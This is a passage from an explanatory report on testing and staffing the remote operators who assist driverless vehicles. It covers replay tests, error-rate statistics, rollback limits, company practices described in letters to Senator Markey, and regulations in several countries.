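The cheapest test is to replay recorded requests. Reviewers watch the whole recording, including what happened after the request, and agree on the right answer. Operators then answer the request after seeing only what the interface would have shown at the time. According to the companies' letters to Markey, Waymo already trains its operators with playback of real events, and May Mobility builds simulations from sessions its operators could have handled better. The test should include scenes whose answer is open to dispute. Mutzenich's team left these out of its experiment, but in a live service the right answer may be "cannot tell", and the company needs to know whether operators will choose it.

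A recording does not change with the operator's answer, and no other vehicle is waiting while the operator thinks. The next stage is therefore a simulated shift with the planned number of machines, in which some requests arrive in groups. Testers plant errors in it, such as a frozen picture, a pedestrian without an outline, or a summary that describes a queuing lorry as parked. Operators also work a similar shift with the present number of machines. People are probably more careful when they know they are being tested, so both scores will be higher than in normal work, but the difference between them is still useful. If operators catch 95 of 100 planted errors with 20 cars each and only 80 with 30, the extra cars are reducing accuracy as well as adding delay.

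Operators start answering requests from real vehicles only after that, beside an experienced colleague who can stop an answer before it goes out. May Mobility's trainees do supervised work with live vehicles first on non-public roads, then on public roads. The colleague should settle on an answer before seeing the operator's. Every answer the colleague stops counts as an error, even though no vehicle acted on it. The extra check slows every request, so this stage gives a good measure of accuracy but a poor one of waiting times.

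### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Share that match the reviewers' answer, separately for each type of question |
| Time to first view | From the moment the machine sends the request until the operator has a current picture |
| Handling time | The operator's time on the request, including any time spent watching afterwards |
| Longest waits | The time to first view that 1 request in 100 exceeds, and the single longest |
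| Abandoned requests | Requests that end without an answer, sorted by cause |
| Harm from standing vehicles | Minutes stopped in a traffic lane, and every blocked emergency crew |

The first measure should also count answers that wrongly release a vehicle separately from answers that wrongly hold it. A company that combines the two could halve its error rate by reducing needless stops, while dangerous releases stayed as common as before.

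Leaving out abandoned requests can make waiting times look shorter than they were. Suppose eight of ten requests reach an operator after 5 seconds, and the machines withdraw the other two after two minutes. The average wait is 5 seconds if the company counts only answered requests, and 28 seconds if it counts all ten. The reason a request ended also matters. The car may have found its own way past an obstacle and needed no operator, or it may have lost its connection and been left without help.

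During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. If the other 30 calls had been on hold for 20 seconds each, the average hold time would have been only about two minutes.

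To measure the harm from stopped vehicles, a company could start with the monthly form of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The form records how long the vehicle stood, the speed limit, whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks, and whether another of the company's vehicles was stuck within 50 metres. But a company should count more stops than the state does. The state's definition, as the California State Assembly explains it, covers vehicles that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then leaves on an operator's advice may therefore not count, although the form has an entry for vehicles that moved on a remote assistant's command.

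Handling time is useful for planning staffing but risky as a target. Motional evaluates its operators partly on how long they take to connect and resolve a request. Waymo evaluates its operators on correctness and handling time together, which is safer because quicker decisions were associated with more collisions in the German left-turn experiment.

### How many clean sessions are enough

Suppose operators answer *n* requests in a test and make no mistakes. Their true error rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the chance of a mistake is *p* each time and the sessions are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

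(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company therefore needs about 30,000 sessions without an error. Ten operators who each answer 40 requests an hour would complete them in 75 hours. Checking every answer, at a minute each, would take another 500 hours of work. Companies usually check only a sample, which provides much weaker evidence. If reviewers check 300 sessions a month and find no errors, one month's results are still consistent with an error rate of 1%.

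A single mistake makes the test longer.

| Mistakes found | Upper bound on the error rate | Sessions needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 78,000 |

The company has to choose the number of sessions in advance. If it keeps adding sessions after each mistake until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. It should also plan more sessions than the minimum, because a good service can easily fail the shortest test. Operators who make one mistake per 30,000 answers on average are three times better than the target, but have only a 37% chance of giving 30,000 answers without a mistake.

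An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is not always good enough either. A fleet that receives 10,000 answers a day would average one wrong answer a day. That is tolerable if the error concerns a dirty seat, but not if it sends a car past a school bus while children are boarding.

### Rare questions need their own test

Suppose one request in 2,000 concerns a stopped school bus. The 30,000 sessions would then include about 15 such requests. If the operators got all 15 right, their error rate on school buses could still be as high as 18%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is slightly too high with so few sessions.) Even a test with no errors at all could therefore provide almost no evidence about the kind of question that went wrong in Austin.

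To show an error rate below 1% on school buses alone, the company needs about 300 answers with no errors. Collecting them from live work would take 600,000 requests, or 1,500 hours for the same ten operators. Replay is much quicker, provided the recordings are different enough. Thirty clips shown to ten operators produce 300 answers, but if glare hides the lights in one clip, several operators will probably get it wrong. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of answers per clip and *r* is how strongly they tend to agree, from 0 to 1. With ten answers per clip and an *r* of 0.2, the 300 answers count as 107 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 2.8%.

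Testers also have to mix the rare questions in with ordinary ones. Operators who see a school bus in every second clip will look for flashing lights, but they may not do so after a morning of clips showing plastic bags. If one question in 50 is about a bus, a test with 300 bus questions needs 15,000 questions in total, or about five shifts of seven and a half hours for each of the ten operators.

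Proving an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would take ten times as many recordings. Few companies will have 3,000 truly different recordings of stopped school buses, so beyond a certain point, adding a check by a second operator is probably more useful than gathering more proof that the first is reliable.

### Raising the number and going back

After these tests, the company can raise the number of machines per operator in small steps, for example from 20 to 24 and then 28. Each step should last long enough to include night shifts, bad weather and the busiest hours of the week. The company should avoid changing the driving software or the display during a step, because then it could not tell which change affected the results.

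It also needs to write down beforehand what would make it go back. These limits are examples:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| An answer wrongly releases a vehicle into serious danger | Return to the earlier number at once and investigate |
| A vehicle waiting for an operator blocks an emergency crew | The same |
| More than 1% of the day's requests wait over a minute | Return the next day |
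| Errors on ordinary questions rise clearly above their earlier level | Return, then repeat the simulated shift |

In the earlier example of ten operators in one pool, 0.4% of requests waited over a minute with 28 machines per operator, and 3% did with 32. The third limit would therefore stop the increase somewhere between 28 and 32 machines per operator.

"Clearly" in the last row depends on the number of answers. If operators have long made mistakes in 1% of ordinary answers, 1,000 answers should contain about 10 mistakes, give or take 3, so 13 could easily be chance. 10,000 answers should contain about 100, give or take 10, and chance would rarely produce 130. A step that lasts only a few days may not produce enough answers to reveal an increase of this size.

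It also has to be possible to return quickly to fewer machines per operator. A company that has already let operators go cannot rehire and retrain them quickly, so it would have to take vehicles off the road, as Zoox does when its operators are too busy. The state can also press a company to reduce its fleet. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, the company agreed to halve its fleet at the California DMV's urging, according to the California State Assembly.

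### Company training, shifts and checks

The letters to Markey describe the following practices. A dash means that the letter gives no details.

| Company | Before live work | Shifts and breaks | Checks on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Courses, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments | 12 hours, three or four days in a row; breaks away from the desk | Reviews of recorded sessions |
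| May Mobility | Multi-day course, simulation test, supervised driving support | About 7 hours of active work; 10 minutes off for every 75 worked, plus lunch | Session database; managers watch live |
| Motional | About 60 days of classes, closed-course practice and supervised work | – | Completion, time to connect and resolve |
| Nuro | Structured qualification | – | Continuous monitoring and audits |
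| Tesla | Classes, time behind the wheel, simulated cases | 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and lunch; at most five days in a row | Weekly audits of selected sessions |
| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, replayed events, supervised live work, a test for each request type | Typically 9 hours; operators can log out for a break | Sampled sessions, monthly coaching |
| Zoox | Training to California's standard | Regular breaks and lunch | Regular tests and live supervision |

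Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get a break after every 75 minutes. Aurora does have a fatigue programme, which gives tired operators time off and bans retaliation against those who report fatigue. Most experiments with operators have lasted two hours or less, too short to show which arrangement is safer. The companies could find out by using their own records to compare error rates in the first and last hours of a shift.

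When an operator makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification and requires remedial training. Tesla takes operators off duty for coaching if an audit reveals a gap in their knowledge. Retraining or coaching makes sense when the operator was careless or poorly trained, but the company should also look for causes in its tools, as Aurora does.

None of the letters gives the share of answers that were correct. Motional comes closest, reporting no crash or near miss that remote assistance caused or contributed to. That record is hard to interpret without the number of sessions. Zero events in 3,000 independent sessions would put the upper bound on the event rate at 1 in 1,000, while zero in 300,000 would put it at 1 in 100,000.

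### Waymo's outside audit

Waymo has gone further than the others by bringing in an outside auditor, the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors reviewed its training and working practices, watched operations during a visit of several days, and confirmed that the programme follows the AVSC's best practice on remote assistance. The letter to Markey adds that they visited one facility (Waymo has four operations centres) and that the audit covered cybersecurity and whether the work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving.

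Waymo's accounts include no error rates, waiting times or number of vehicles per operator, and no test of the operators' answers. The audit is good evidence that the company has suitable procedures and follows them. It does not show how often a well-trained operator following those procedures makes a mistake about a school bus, as one did in Austin two months after the announcement. An auditor could measure that with the replay test above, using recordings the company did not choose.

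The check on definitions also leaves a legal question open, because an industry best practice cannot settle whether a court would treat someone who assists a car remotely as its driver. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that providing "one additional input" can be enough to make someone a driver. He says one could even argue that a Waymo car drops to SAE Level 2, where a human has to supervise the driving, for the few tens of seconds when it asks for help.

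### What the law requires of operators

California's DMV regulations, adopted on 28 April 2026, require remote assistants to have a valid driving licence and training for each type of request they answer, and to be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it there. The regulations set no maximum number of vehicles per operator, but the company must describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many operators to have available. The same requirements apply to commercial services and tests.

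Remote drivers face stricter rules than remote assistants. They need a state permit and must have held a licence for three years, and their employer has to assess the risk of fatigue. Those who drive heavy trucks must also follow the limits on truckers' working hours. The section on remote assistants doesn't require a fatigue assessment or limit their hours, although a tired assistant can also misread a signal.

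Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be aware of the vehicle's situation. This rule is more useful than a staffing ratio because it limits the longest wait. The department can now also restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed without suspending its permit (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The duty to report immobilised vehicles began in late August, 120 days after the rules took effect.

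Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to require a technical supervisor for driverless vehicles. The supervisor must assess manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, deactivate it when it signals the need, and contact the passengers after it has stopped in a minimal risk condition. A 2022 ordinance sets the supervisor's technical qualifications but does not set a number of vehicles per supervisor.

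In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators, companies responsible for detecting and handling problems on journeys when nobody on board is in charge of the vehicle. The Act leaves most details to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

China's transport ministry did set a ratio. Its trial guidelines of December 2023 call for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully automated taxis. If each car requested 45 seconds of help every half hour, an operator with three cars would have four and a half minutes of work an hour. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it doesn't account for how often the cars need help. The rules in all three countries are new, so a company should look for amendments before it plans its staffing.

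Lawmakers also disagree about where operators may work. Senator Edward J. Markey's office objects that half of Waymo's operators hold a Philippine licence instead of an American one. California accepts foreign licences, as its DMV confirmed to the state assembly. One wrong answer from Michigan does not show that the two groups are equally reliable. Waymo could test this by giving both groups the same recorded requests, which would provide better evidence than their licences.

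### The dispute over request rates

The seven companies' reasons for withholding their request rates from Markey differ:

- Waymo wrote that the figure would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and its plans for growth. It also called the raw number "not material" to judging the ADS, because the cars resolve most requests themselves.
- Nuro cited security and privacy as well as trade secrets.
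- Tesla and May Mobility relied on commercial confidentiality, and May Mobility added that the figures are not comparable.
- Interiano described Aurora's operational details as sensitive and offered a private briefing.
- Motional and Zoox gave no reason.

Markey responded by publishing the letters and, in a letter to NHTSA on 31 March, urging the regulator to investigate remote assistance across the industry (Markey, 2026). He accepted that operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but argued that the promise of fewer road deaths depends on an honest account of how the vehicles work. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced a bill to set standards for operators' location and qualifications, network delay and reporting. His AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January, would make companies report miles travelled and unplanned stoppages (Office of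 Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Those figures would show some failures of remote assistance, but not how many requests operators answered.

The companies' commercial argument against publishing the figures is reasonable, since a rival could learn something from a falling request rate. It is much weaker against giving them to a regulator in confidence, which Aurora's offer of a briefing suggests is possible. A regulator needs the number of answered requests to judge the operators, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a wrong answer was one in a thousand or one in a million. Waymo is right, though, that a raw count is a poor measure of how well its cars drive.
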